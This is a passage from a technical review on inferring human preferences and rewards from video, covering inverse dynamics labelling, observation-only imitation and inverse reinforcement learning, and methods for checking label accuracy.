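They tested this in mazes of 10 × 10, 20 × 20 and 50 × 50 squares. With enough labels, a linear IDM, about the simplest kind of classifier, identified every action correctly, while a linear policy never did. A larger neural network could learn the policy, but it needed more labels than the linear IDM, and the difference grew with the size of the maze.

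When the goal moved between demonstrations, the IDM reached perfect accuracy without the goal's location as an input, whereas cloning did not. Not needing the location makes labelling easier, but it also means that an IDM can label every action correctly while containing no information about what the person was trying to reach.

The other reason is that an expert's choices can be random even when the effect of each action is clear. Morin and colleagues compared three experts that crossed an empty 20 × 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Every path that only goes right and down takes 38 steps, so all are equally good, and the experts differed in how likely they were to go right. With few labels, cloning did worse as the expert became more random. The IDM-based method declined much less, because a move to the right looks the same however often the expert makes it.

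The agent scored 1 for reaching the far corner within 38 steps and 0 otherwise. This score is a sensible test of navigation, but an agent that copied entirely the wrong mixture of right and down moves could still get a perfect score.

In a variation on the maze, the agent sometimes stayed put whatever action it took. The frames before and after were then identical, so the inverse dynamics model (IDM) could only guess the action the expert usually took in that square. This did little harm to the copied policy unless the agent never moved.

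The advantage of IDMs varied more in harder tasks. With 2.6 million unlabelled transitions, IDM labelling clearly beat cloning in nine of 16 simple video games and gained little or nothing in the rest. On average it helped more in games where the character moves only when the player acts than in games with gravity, momentum or moving platforms. LAPO, Schmidt and Jiang's latent-action method, often did much better than either when labels were scarce. Morin and colleagues improved LAPO by attaching the decoder to the network that infers the codes rather than to the policy that copies them. Both versions tended to fall behind when labels were plentiful.

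They also tried two robot benchmarks, using recorded actions for about 5% of the demonstrations. This was 10 demonstrations for Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and two for each of ten longer tasks in LIBERO-10. Methods based on an IDM beat cloning in most comparisons, with the largest margin on Push-T, where the action is the pusher's position.

All of this assumes that the labelled and unlabelled demonstrations come from the same expert doing the same task. Morin and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch would be more realistic. When a video shows a stranger's kitchen, the labelled demonstrations usually come from someone else, so their results are a best case for both label accuracy and imitation.

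### Agents trained on screen recordings

Computer use suits IDMs because if a "k" appears in a text box, the person probably pressed K. Since 2025, several groups have trained agents on labelled screen recordings, and a few report how accurate the labels were.

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turned 39,000 YouTube tutorials into 1.52 million labelled steps. One model detects actions in the video, and another fills in details such as where the person clicked. On recordings with known actions, the first model detected 70% of actions overall but only 8% of key presses, which, unlike typed text, often leave little trace on screen. In a sample of 500, reviewers judged 65.8% of the details correct.

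An agent trained on these labels and then on clean human demonstrations completed 15.8% of tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks. An agent trained only on the clean demonstrations completed 9.3%, and using half the video gave 13.3%. These rates are low by current standards, but the gain is impressive for such patchy labels.

Inferring preferences from the same labels would be risky. Pressing Escape or an undo shortcut can be the clearest sign that someone disliked what just happened, and the labels probably omit most of these key presses. The reviewers also counted a label as correct if the action would plausibly have produced the change on screen. If a person copied text with a keyboard shortcut, a label recording a click on a "copy" button could count as correct but be useless for finding out which method she prefers.

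Lu and colleagues also had GPT-5 use the inferred action, the frames and the speech in the video to write a short "inner monologue" stating the purpose of each step. These explanations can help an agent, but nobody asked the people in the videos whether these were their reasons.

*The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a much larger project, in which Standard Intelligence trained an IDM on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings and used it to label 11 million hours of video. In the company's tests, agents trained on the inferred labels controlled the mouse better than agents trained on the contractors' true actions, but improved more slowly at typing and verbal tasks. The company blames the slower improvement on noise from the IDM. It gives no figure for label accuracy. The contractor data also ran short, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of label quality from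 the effect of the amount of video.

*D2E* did something similar with games, training a model on 259 hours of recorded play and more than 1,000 hours that an IDM had labelled. The model was later adapted to robots, and *D2E* reports 96.6% success at handling objects and 83.3% at navigation. The model evidently learned something useful about movement from the games, but its success on robots is very weak evidence of what the players enjoyed.

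*NitroGen* (2026) avoids much of the guessing about which buttons were pressed by using 71,000 hours of video in which the player has put a live picture of the controller on screen, so software can read the buttons directly. This can reveal a press that has no effect in the game. *Pixels to Keys* (2026) warns that game IDMs are often judged by overall accuracy, which can hide failures on rare actions, and found that its own model performed unevenly across the mechanics of Cyberpunk 2077. Measuring success is also laborious, and *Pixels to Play* (2025) calls it time-consuming to set up automated evaluation for even one game.

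### What happens when the labels get worse

The closest thing to a direct test of label quality comes from Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*. They trained an IDM on more than 600,000 steps that a program had taken on live web pages, then labelled 53,125 tutorial videos. For comparison, they labelled the same videos with an earlier method, TongUI, which asks an existing computer-use agent called UI-TARS to name each action. On held-out web pages, the IDM got 91.7% of actions completely right and TongUI got 72.3%. Song and colleagues then trained two agents on each set of labels:

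| Agent and benchmark | Success without the videos | With TongUI's labels | With the IDM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-VL on OSWorld | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS on OSWorld | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS on WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

The less accurate labels helped Qwen, which could hardly do the tasks, but made UI-TARS worse. How much labelling error an agent can tolerate therefore seems to depend on what it can already do, so one agent's improvement doesn't show that the labels are accurate enough for agents in general.

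The experiment compares only two levels of accuracy, and the two labellers probably differ in the kinds of mistakes they make as well as the number. TongUI's labels also come from UI-TARS, so in two of the three rows UI-TARS was learning from its own predicted labels. The accuracy figures were measured on web pages, not the tutorial videos. Song and colleagues suspect that TongUI's labels were even less accurate on Windows, where UI-TARS performs poorly.

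Other researchers have added errors to known actions, which gives them much more control. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) simulated teachers who took the best action plus a random error. The tasks were crossing an intersection, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a racing car. In one series of tests, they drew the error uniformly between −σ and σ. As σ rose from 0 to 1 (the size of the largest possible action), every method they tried got worse, and in the racing task all of them ended up close to chance.

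Their own method, Counter-BC, performed best overall. It lets the learner replace a recorded action with a nearby one if that makes the policy simpler and more confident. Another method, BCND, favours the most common actions, and sometimes performed better when the teacher was usually exactly right but occasionally made a random error.

Both ideas make sense for imitation but could damage the evidence about preferences. If the learner kept only her most common action, the woman who scrubs on 80 evenings and soaks on 20 would appear to always scrub. This may produce a cleaner kitchen, but it discards the 20 soaks, which were the evidence of how strongly she preferred scrubbing.

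The simulated errors in Counter-BC had the same distribution in every state and averaged zero, so a learner with enough data could average them out. Sagheb and Losey also collected demonstrations from 20 people, whose mistakes may well have depended on the situation, but the researchers couldn't control those mistakes.

*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) includes tests with biased noise, which is a little closer to an IDM's errors. But its main set-up corrupts states and actions at random and independently of each other. The method finds unusual data points and repairs them, so it might not help with an IDM that misses scrubs whenever the light is dim, because labels that are wrong in the same way every time don't look unusual. Chen and colleagues also note that rare actions, such as grasping an object, can be essential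 to a task, and they added a step to avoid mistaking them for errors.

I found few controlled imitation studies with errors that depend on the state, the kind that matters most here. As an analogy, *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) altered the images in robot demonstrations by tiny amounts and left the action labels untouched. With random changes, the robot succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 74.2% for clean images. When changes of the same maximum size varied with the action, success fell to zero because the robot learned to read the action from the altered pixels. The structure of label errors could also matter far more than their size, but this study didn't test that.

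### How a good policy can hide a bad reward

There are several ways for an agent to succeed even though its labels imply the wrong preferences. The following examples use made-up numbers.

A policy trained on wrong action labels can still succeed if feedback lets it keep correcting its remaining error. Suppose a hospital porter wheels a bed down a corridor, and at each step he corrects 80% of any drift from the centre. If smoothing halves these corrections in the inferred labels, a robot that copies them corrects only 40%. When the bed starts 50 cm off centre, the porter brings it within 2 cm after two steps, while the robot is still 18 cm off. After eight steps the robot is less than 1 cm off, and it delivers the bed without touching a wall.

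Now suppose a learner explains the corrections with a reward that penalises the square of the distance from the centre and the square of the steering effort. Without discounting, correcting a share k of the drift is optimal when:

penalty on distance / penalty on effort = k² / (1 − k)

The porter's 80% gives a ratio of 3.2, while the labelled 40% gives 0.27, so he appears to care a twelfth as much about staying in the centre, relative to effort, as he really does.

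Later training can also hide the error. The woman scrubs on 55 evenings in 100, but the labels show her scrubbing on only 44, so a robot that copies the labels scrubs on 44. If its owner then gives it a point for every pan that is clean by bedtime, it will learn to scrub every evening. The robot's behaviour no longer shows the labelling error, but a reward inferred from the labels would still favour soaking. VPT's reinforcement learning could have hidden errors in this way, as could the clean demonstrations that Lu and colleagues used in the second stage of training.

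Third, the IDM may mistake one action for another that achieves the task equally well. Suppose a vegetarian always makes soup with a vegetable stock cube, and the IDM labels it as chicken stock because the cubes look alike. A robot that copies the labels makes soup every time, so it scores 100% on a test that checks only whether it made soup. But a reward learner infers from the same labels that she likes chicken stock.

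Failed imitation isn't reliable evidence of a bad reward either. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* corrects the wrist positions in its IDM's labels because the IDM estimates them less accurately than hand reconstruction does. Without the correction, a robot might reach slightly to one side of a bottle and fail to pick it up. The labels could still show which object the person reached for, which may be enough to learn the reward.

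### When the setting stays the same

Someone who only wants beds moved along that one corridor could reasonably ignore all this. A reward that fits the labels will reproduce the labelled behaviour in the place where it was learned, so if copying the labels works there, following the reward should work too. How the porter really feels about the centre of the corridor doesn't matter for that purpose. I think this is right for many of the agents above, whose developers want them to complete tasks and don't need to know what the people who make tutorials prefer.

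Successful imitation shows that the inferred reward is right only if the success test covers everything the person cares about. For example, a robot cooking for a vegetarian in her own kitchen, with her usual ingredients, might still serve her soup made with chicken stock. A test that checks only whether the robot made soup would not detect the mistake.

The effect of a wrong reward also depends on how closely the robot follows it. A robot that copies the pan labels scrubs on 44 evenings instead of 55, which its owner may not notice. A robot that maximises the inferred reward never scrubs, because soaking always has a slightly higher inferred reward. The owner loses little because she was nearly indifferent, but the same thing can happen with preferences that matter more, as it did with the door and the cat.

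Even the porter's robot is reliable only while the job stays the same. Suppose the hospital buys beds so heavy that the same correction carries ten times the effort penalty. The porter's true preferences would lead him to correct 43% of the drift at each step, so a bed that started 50 cm off centre would be about 5 cm off after four steps. A robot using the inferred reward would correct 15% at each step, leaving the bed 26 cm off.

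## Can preferences be learned from video without action labels?

Several methods learn a reward from video without inferring actions, so an IDM's errors can't affect them. They need something to replace the missing actions, usually an assumption that the demonstrator cares only about what the camera can see. Most of the evidence is again about how well robots do tasks, but two experiments test the learned reward itself.

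### Matching what happens on film

One approach is to train an agent until its behaviour looks like the demonstrations. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does this with recorded actions. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's, and rewards the agent when the classifier classifies the agent's pairs as the expert's. A variant called GAIfO compares pairs of successive states instead, so it doesn't need the expert's actions.

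Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, worked out what the variant gives up. If the same transition probabilities apply to the agent and the expert, then:

KL(state-action pairs) = KL(transitions) + KL(inverse dynamics)

Each term is a KL divergence between the agent and the expert. The left side compares how often each state-action pair occurs, and the next term compares how often each pair of successive states occurs. The last term, the inverse dynamics disagreement, compares the actions behind the same transition. Because this term is never negative, an agent that matches the expert's state-action frequencies also matches the expert's transitions, but it can match the transitions while taking different actions.

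Suppose a robot at the door pushes 80% of the time and the demonstrator pushes 20% of the time. Their actions differ by 0.83 on this measure. The door opens 84% of the time for the robot and 66% for the demonstrator, which is a difference of 0.08 on the same measure. The remaining 0.75 is inverse dynamics disagreement. The video therefore contains about a tenth of the difference between them. The robot can still find the right rate of pushing, because no other rate makes the door open 66% of the time, but it has a much weaker signal to learn from.

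Video without action labels can't distinguish between two actions that look the same on film. Suppose a woman scrubs her pan gently on 90% of evenings and hard on 10%, and the film doesn't show the difference. A robot that scrubs hard half the time then matches the film perfectly, even though the KL divergence of its choices from hers is 0.51 nats. More video won't reduce that disagreement.

The disagreement disappears when only one action could have produced each transition, as on a road map. Yang and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent could reach the next square in several ways, such as walking or jumping. When there was only one way to move, GAIL and GAIfO earned the same reward. As the number of ways increased, both did worse and the gap between them widened.

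One method narrows the gap between imitation with and without action labels by also rewarding the agent for varied actions and varied states. If each action always has the same result in a given state, this limits how much the agent and the expert can differ in the actions they use to produce the same change. On a simulated four-legged ant, the method scored 2,800, compared with −1,415 for GAIfO, which also learns without action labels, and 5,509 for GAIL, which was given the true actions. On an easy pole-balancing task, all three scored close to the maximum. The extra reward depends only on the agent's own behaviour, so it helps the agent imitate but adds no information about which actions the expert chose.

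### Rewards that depend only on the state

A classifier's score is also an awkward record of preferences because it measures how the demonstrations differ from the agent's current behaviour, so it changes as the agent improves. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that such scores usually can't be reused for new tasks.

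Their method instead looks for the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions most probable. They prove that if the reward depends only on the state, this is equivalent to choosing the reward parameters θ that minimise:

value of the best policy under θ − value of the demonstrator's policy under θ

"Value" here includes a bonus for randomness, which makes the best policy Boltzmann-rational. The demonstrator's bonus depends on her actions, which the video doesn't show, but it is the same for every θ and so doesn't affect which θ is best. The rest of her value is the total reward of the states she visited, so those states are enough to fit the reward. This is the same matching rule that removed the labels from the gradient earlier, and it also works when the reward is a neural network.

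The result requires several things to be true:

- The demonstrator's reward depends only on the state, and her choices are Boltzmann-rational.
- The learner has the states themselves. With video, it first has to estimate them from the frames.
- The learner can find out which states a policy would lead to in the demonstrator's environment. Zeng and colleagues let it practise there.

The last condition is hard to meet with human video because a robot practises with its own body. If the robot drops one plate in ten and the woman never drops any, a learner that ignores the difference in skill will attribute the difference in dropped plates to her preferences.

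If the reward is a smooth function of its parameters and every policy eventually settles into a stable pattern of states, the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the fit. That point is certain to be the best fit only if the reward is a weighted sum of features.

Even the best fit may not be the true reward. Potential shaping usually makes a state-only reward depend on the action, because different actions lead to different next states. Requiring a state-only reward excludes those versions. But a condition in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) implies that some ambiguity remains if the potential can vary in a way that no action affects. For example, nothing the woman does in her kitchen changes the weather, so her behaviour fits a reward in which she loves rain just as well as one in which she hates it. Some behaviour is also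 less informative. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that, for people who always act optimally, some policies are consistent with a larger range of state-only rewards than others.

Zeng and colleagues tested their method on five simulated bodies, with a single demonstration of each. The state-only version scored higher than the version with actions on two of them and came within about 6% on the other three. They also learned a state-only reward from one simulated ant and used it to train another ant whose body worked differently. The second ant scored 188, compared with 320 when trained on the true reward and 156 with the best rival method. This is better evidence about the reward than imitation in the original setting, because a reward must be at least partly right to be useful in a new body. However, the learner received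 the simulator's states rather than video.

### Rewards from progress

Video has an order, and some methods use it as a substitute for a reward. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a model to look at two frames from a demonstration and predict how far apart they are:

progress from frame u to frame v = (v − u) / (T − 1)

T is the number of frames in the video. In a video of 101 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 70 counts as progress of 0.5, and the reverse counts as −0.5. The backward pairs teach the model what undoing the task looks like, which is useful because the demonstrations contain no failures. When a robot practises, its reward at each step is the predicted progress from one frame to the next.

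The tests covered ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or putting a basketball in a basket. The model learned from 100 videos of each task, all showing the same kind of robot, without action labels. After 200,000 steps of practice, the robot succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten tasks. TimeRewarder beat the other methods of learning from video on nine tasks, and it beat the benchmark's hand-written reward on nine. Liu and colleagues think the hand-written reward gives too little feedback before the robot touches the object.

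These results are limited evidence that preferences can be learned from video. If the predictions are consistent, the rewards in an episode add up to the progress between its first and last frames, whatever happened in between. As Liu and colleagues point out, this makes the method closely related to potential shaping, which can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In the main tests, the robot also received a signal from the simulator whenever it completed the task. The videos may therefore have affected how quickly the robot learned more than what goal it pursued.

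For three of the tasks, Liu and colleagues combined 20 videos of human demonstrations with one video of the simulated robot. This worked much better than using either source alone, and the human videos alone led to low success rates.

The main assumption is that later frames are better. Liu and colleagues justify it by supposing that the demonstrator incurs a fixed penalty at every step until she reaches a goal, and takes the shortest route there. In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues estimate how far a frame lies between a starting image and a goal image, and also explicitly assume that demonstrations progress steadily towards the goal.

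A progress reward, which treats later frames as closer to the goal, is reasonable for a drawer, but much of what people value happens before the end. If a man takes an hour over his coffee because he enjoys it, a progress reward treats the empty cup as his goal and the hour as a delay. The later frames of a dinner party video show dirty plates and empty bottles, so a robot that learned from such videos might try to produce those as quickly as possible.

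Interruptions cause another error. Verghese and Atkeson note that people often hesitate or break off to do something else, which makes every earlier frame look further from the goal. If a cook takes a five-minute phone call with the pan half scrubbed, the frames before the call seem five minutes further from a clean pan than they were.

Movements that go back and forth are also a problem. Liu and colleagues describe a robot hand that looks the same when it reaches for a drawer as when it withdraws after putting something inside. If the two moments are four steps and one step from the end, the model predicts the average, 2.5, for both. They suggest also giving the model several earlier frames, which would help with the hand but not with the dinner party.

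Another reason PROGRESSOR's reward is hard to interpret as a preference is that training lowers the scores of the robot's own attempts. Ayalew and colleagues keep training the model to give these attempts 90% of its current estimate of their progress, so that it doesn't overrate clumsy ones. This helped on several tasks, especially opening a door and using a hammer. On a simple reaching task, however, the robot's performance peaked early and then declined, perhaps because the correction penalised attempts that had become as good as the demonstrations.

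### Rewards from predicted motion

Verghese and Atkeson's method, which rewards a robot when objects move as they do in human video, doesn't measure distance to a goal. It tracks points on the relevant objects and predicts where each one will go next. When the robot attempts the task, each point gets a score:

score = the larger of 0 and cos(angle between predicted and actual movement)

A tracked point scores 1 if it moves in the predicted direction and 0 if it moves sideways or backwards. The reward at each step combines the scores of all tracked points.

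Verghese and Atkeson tested this reward on a real robot arm. The robot began with a policy cloned from ten demonstrations with recorded actions, then practised for 100 episodes, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The comparison method, VIP, scores each frame by its estimated distance from a goal image.

| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with predicted motion |
|---|---|---|---|
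| Opening a microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Folding a cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wiping a counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

Each figure for practice is an average of three runs, some of which differed widely. Verghese and Atkeson also point out that VIP is a general model that works from a goal image, while they trained their own model separately for each task.

The failures suggest why VIP did worse. In one episode, the robot missed the microwave's handle but pulled back anyway. VIP still gave it some reward because the movement looked right, while the motion model gave none because the microwave hadn't moved. In one cloth-folding run, VIP's reward led the robot to skip the first corner and hover where its hand would have been at the end.

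The motion model's reward does not depend on the speed of a movement, so closing a cupboard softly and slamming it can receive the same reward. Verghese and Atkeson also remove frames in which nothing moves by at least half a pixel, so the model learns nothing from a person who chooses to wait.

One important part of the reward didn't come from the videos. In early tests the reward was always positive, and finishing the task ended the episode, so the robot kept moving the objects around to collect more reward. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from the reward at every step, which made it better to finish quickly. Adding a constant to a reward has no effect when episodes have a fixed length, but here it determined whether the reward favored finishing.

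### Rewards from the robot's own practice

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) describes MPAIL2, a system that learns a reward from demonstrations without needing action labels, hand-written rewards or earlier training. It compresses each observation into a code and learns a world model, which predicts the next code from the current code and the robot's action. The reward scores pairs of successive codes, and training raises the scores of the demonstrations and lowers those of everything the robot has done so far. Before each movement, the robot uses the world model to predict the results of several hundred short plans and favours those with the highest predicted reward.

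A real robot arm learned to pick up a small block and put it down past a line in under 40 minutes, starting from nothing. It succeeded 82% of the time. Han and colleagues compared it with a policy cloned from the same demonstrations with their actions:

| Task on a real robot | MPAIL2, best saved version | MPAIL2, last version | Cloning with true actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100% | 62% | 94% |
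| Picking up and placing a block | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% |
| Pushing a block, one outside camera only | 63% | 59% | 26% |

Han and colleagues chose the best version after testing the saved ones, so the last version better indicates what a user would get without such testing. They also tried a reinforcement learning method that received both actions and rewards, but it never succeeded on the real robot. In the pick-and-place task, it didn't touch the block in the time available, so it rarely received any reward. Its score of zero shows that it learned too slowly, not that its reward was worse than MPAIL2's.

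The demonstrations were also much more informative than human video. People operated the same robot remotely, and in most tasks the learner received images from two cameras along with the robot's joint positions and speeds, which reveal a lot about the missing actions. The test with one outside camera is closer to ordinary video, but the footage still showed the robot rather than a person.

In one of their experiments, they used a simulated version of the pushing task to compare MPAIL2's usual reward, which scores what happened next, with one that scores the state and the action. They inferred the demonstrations' missing actions from the movement of the robot's hand. The robot succeeded about equally often with either reward. Early in training, both rewards also ranked its attempts in roughly the right order. Late in training, the usual reward still had a rank correlation of 0.27 with the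 true reward, while the reward that used inferred actions had a correlation of 0.00.

The two rewards would have seemed equally good if judged by success alone. Han and colleagues suggest that late in training the robot acted much like the demonstrations, so its actions no longer distinguished good attempts from bad ones, but the results still did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels, because accurate labels might have had the same problem. A correlation of 0.27 is also modest.

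Data from the real robot gave another reason for caution. The trained reward was strongly related to how close the block ended up to the goal, but the outputs of networks with random, untrained weights were often related to it just as strongly, sometimes in the wrong direction. These relationships can be strong without training because almost any function of the image changes when the block moves. Training made the direction right, but the strength of the relationship was no evidence that the reward had captured the task.

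### What the visible result leaves out

Many of people's preferences are about how they do things. Yang and colleagues point out that countless combinations of forces in the joints of a robotic hand can produce the same change of pose, and the same is true of a human arm. A state-only reward can depend on how an action is done if the state includes that information, such as how fast a cupboard door closes, but it can't account for effort that isn't visible.

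The learner can then mistake dislike of effort for dislike of the outcome. The demonstrator at the door pushes 20% of the time, from which a state-only learner infers that she values an open door 4.6 units less than a shut one. But she would push equally often if she valued an open door 2 units more than a shut one and disliked pushing by about 2 units. Pushing raises the chance of an open door by only 0.3, so she would gain an average of 0.6 units from the result and lose about 2 to the effort. If so, an assistant with the inferred reward would keep the door shut even though she would prefer it open. Recorded actions wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, since she pushes at the same rate under both, but observing her with a door that opens at the touch of a button might.

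Chance is another problem, because a learner that matches results treats lucky ones as deliberate. If the demonstrator makes ten attempts at the door, there is more than a one-in-four chance that it opens eight or more times. If it opens eight times, the learner infers that she pushed 67% of the time and that an open door is worth 2.3 units more to her than a shut one. A record of her actions would probably have shown only a few pushes.

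Luck averages out over enough video if the video is a fair sample, but people tend to keep the recordings that turned out well. Verghese and Atkeson note that large collections of human video generally contain only successful demonstrations. If a collection included only clips in which the door opened, the recorded success rate would be 100%, though even constant pushing opens the door only 90% of the time. The learner would then infer the strongest preference for open doors that its method allows, and more clips would increase its confidence in that inference.

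### Two people, one video

Asha and Ben both have mice, and each has a cat. Every evening they can put the cat in the kitchen themselves, leave the cat flap unlocked or lock it. If the flap is unlocked, the cat always goes in by itself. A camera on the kitchen floor shows whether the cat is there but not how it got in.

| | Puts the cat in | Leaves the flap unlocked | Locks the flap | Cat on film |
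|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 45% | 45% | 10% | 90% |
| Ben | 10% | 80% | 10% | 90% |

For simplicity, we set β to 1, ignore future rewards and assume that neither Asha nor Ben cares whether the flap is locked, except for its effect on the cat. Asha leaves the flap unlocked 4.5 times as often as she locks it, so having the cat in the kitchen is worth ln 4.5, or 1.50, to her. She puts the cat in just as often, so she doesn't care how it gets there. For Ben, the cat's presence is worth ln 8, or 2.08, but putting it there himself is worth −2.08. He would like the mice gone, but he is much more willing to let the cat get to them than to put it there himself.

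A state-only learner receives the same film of both. Two of the three actions bring the cat in, and the learner has to give those two the same value. If x is the value of having the cat in the kitchen, then:

2eˣ / (2eˣ + 1) = 0.9

This gives an x of 1.50 for both people. That is right for Asha but too low for Ben, whose reluctance it leaves out.

The mistake starts to matter when the flap jams shut and the cat can get into the kitchen only if someone puts it there. Asha then puts her cat in on 82% of evenings. Ben does so on 50%, because his wish to be rid of the mice exactly balances his reluctance. The inferred reward predicts 82% for both, and a robot that maximised it would put Ben's cat in the kitchen every evening.

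Inferring the actions from the video wouldn't help, because an IDM would assign actions to the evenings when the cat is in the kitchen based on how often the policy that generated its training data took each action. A second camera pointed at the flap would show the difference between Asha and Ben within a few evenings.

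## How can label quality be checked before a reward is trusted?

A researcher can check inferred action labels in five steps. The first four test the labels and the conclusions that depend on them, and the last tests the reward itself. No published study appears to have run all five on a reward learned from inferred actions, so the evidence for each step comes from work on label accuracy, text labelling or robot rewards.

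### 1. Record what some of the demonstrators really did

The researcher first needs the true actions for a random sample of the video. A keystroke logger, a second camera or a sensor in a tool such as a scrubbing brush could supply them. Reviewers who label the same frames as the inverse dynamics model (IDM) are a poor substitute, because they can't see what the frames leave out.

The sample should come from the people whose preferences are being learned. In the door example, 71% of the sampled labels are right for the impatient people whose data trained the IDM, but only 39% for the patient demonstrator. The door responds to everyone in the same way, so the confusion matrix is the same for both, which makes it more useful than overall accuracy. With real video the matrix may change too, since people have different kitchens and scrub in different ways. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls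 label quality "under-discussed" and warns that the errors of inverse models accumulate at the edges of the data.

Each group of states that matters to the conclusion, such as evenings with guests or evenings without, needs its own confusion matrix. Averages also hide differences between actions. When Lu and colleagues had reviewers check labels from YouTube tutorials, 71% of the click labels passed, but only 36% of the key-press labels did.

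The number of recorded actions needed to estimate one error rate is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected error rate, d is the acceptable margin, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that gives 95% confidence. To measure a 5% error rate to within one percentage point:

n = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

Measuring how often the IDM misses a scrub in one group of states takes about 1,825 real scrubs, which is five years' worth for someone who scrubs one pan every evening. Other error rates and other groups of states need their own samples. The figure of 1,825 also holds only if the label errors are independent. If each evening supplies ten labels whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, to about 10,000.

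Published tests are much smaller. Song and colleagues tested their inverse dynamics model on 100 transitions per action type, enough to measure a 5% error rate to within about four percentage points. Lu and colleagues' reviewers checked only 22 drags and approved about 37% of them, so the true approval rate could easily be from 16% to 57%.

For rare actions, even 1,825 recordings may not be enough to correct the inferred labels. If the researcher knows the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, the corrected figure for the cook's use of steel wool could still be anywhere from zero to 2.1% of washes. Counting her uses directly in the recordings gives an estimate accurate to within about half a percentage point, so the researcher would do better to use that count and ignore the inferred labels.

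Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found something similar with text in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They used language models to label documents for 37 social science tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. With 100 human labels alone, researchers would have found a non-existent effect about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and machine labels without a correction. A model's labelling performance explained little of the risk, so a good accuracy score is not enough to justify skipping the other steps.

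Recorded actions can sometimes be used to correct for errors in the remaining labels. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* reports a simulation in which systematic errors gave an estimate the wrong sign, and two corrections based on checked labels recovered the true value. The corrections Baumann and colleagues tested reduced false findings, but they also raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

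### 2. Check that the actions leave different traces

If two actions look the same on film, more labelling will not reveal a preference between them. To test for this, the researcher can take equal numbers of clips of each action, hide the true labels and measure how often the IDM identifies the action correctly. Equal numbers stop the IDM from scoring well by guessing the more common action.

At the door, the best strategy is to guess "push" when it opens and "wait" when it stays shut. If pushes and waits are equally common, this is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing without the video.

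Screen recordings often don't show clearly which action a person took. For *Desktop-Delta Bench*, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) logged people's mouse and keyboard actions and saved the screen just before and after each one. Human reviewers then discarded any pair of screens that didn't clearly show the action's effect or that more than one action could explain. They kept 1,550 of 2,732 pairs. An IDM used on ordinary recordings would also have to label pairs like the 43% they discarded.

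Even on the clear pairs, the best of eight models had an F1 score of 0.66 for recognising keyboard commands, compared with 0.96 for clicks. (F1 combines the share of real actions a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct.) That model identified the exact keys in 46% of the commands. Saving a file may change only one character in the window's title bar, which makes it hard to tell careful users from careless ones.

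If two actions fail this test, the researcher can merge them into one label, such as "cleaned the pan by hand", and draw no conclusion about which the person prefers. The researcher can instead add a sensor that can distinguish the two actions.

A related check is to carry out the labelled actions and see whether they reproduce the video. *RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) did this with computer-generated videos of robots. An IDM labelled each video, a simulator replayed the labelled actions, and a classifier compared the simulated movement with the movement in the video. The researchers checked 400 samples by hand and found 27 with a realistic video but the wrong actions. The replay test caught 70% of these, while a filter that judged only whether the video was plausible caught 4%. Removing the samples that failed the checks raised a robot's average success rate from 22.7% to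 29.3%.

Discarding doubtful labels is riskier when the aim is to infer preferences. Suppose the woman scrubs on 55 evenings and soaks on 45, and a filter throws out half the scrubs because her back hides the sink. She then appears to scrub on only 38% of evenings, even if every remaining label is right. The researcher should count what the filter removes and compare that count with the recorded actions.

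The researcher can also change a detail unrelated to the action and see whether the label changes. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025) describes retouching only the cracks on a tree trunk in a Minecraft frame. The IDM's label changed from "attack" to "attack, back", although the player's movement was the same. That sensitivity was useful for detecting flaws in generated video, but in real footage a compression error could also change the label.

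### 3. Redraw the labels many times

An IDM may assign 95% probability to one label and 55% to the next. To find out whether the doubtful labels matter, the researcher can draw a new label for every transition from the IDM's probabilities, infer a reward from the new set, and repeat this a few hundred times. If a preference has the same sign in nearly all of the inferred rewards, its direction doesn't depend on how the uncertain transitions were labeled. If the sign changes in a quarter of them, the direction is unknown.

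The probabilities must first be calibrated, which means that labels with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares robots' confidence with how often they complete a task, and finds that the two don't always match. One of its remedies adjusts the confidence for each part of the robot's action separately. Researchers could recalibrate an IDM in a similar way, using the actions recorded in the first step.

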